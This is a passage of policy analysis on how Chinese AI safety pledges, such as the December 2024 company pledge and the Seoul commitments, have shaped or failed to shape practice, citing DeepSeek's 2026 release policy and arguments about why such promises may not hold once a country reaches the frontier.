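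Chinese companies have more demanding audiences. Officials can ask a signatory for reports, as CAICT did within weeks of the December 2024 pledge, and foreign customers can choose another model. DeepSeek signed that pledge, commissioned an outside test in 2026 and then published its release policy. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy uses red-line categories from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, whose first edition, in July 2025, was only a voluntary example. Within a year and a half, a document with no legal force had contributed to a leading developer's release rules. European regulation and the alarm over hacking may have done more than the pledge to prompt the policy, but without the earlier documents DeepSeek would have had to invent its own categories.

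Other commitments have weakened over time. The revised company pledge dropped its commitment to research "uncontrollable elements", and none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by late 2025.

Unenforceable promises between governments may still help lower-level officials. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space" by admitting that AI endangers both countries. Officials who want to discuss testing with the other side are safer once their own leader has said so.

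Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises about AI may fail when they matter most. Power may shift, and a reputation that seems valuable today may then look trivial beside the gains from a decisive lead. Intentions may also change, because new leaders can take over and the same leaders may want more once they can get it. Both problems apply to commitments that China made while it was behind. For example, DeepSeek's strictest tier takes effect only when one of its models reaches the global frontier, which is also when the company and the Chinese government would have the most to gain from releasing that model.
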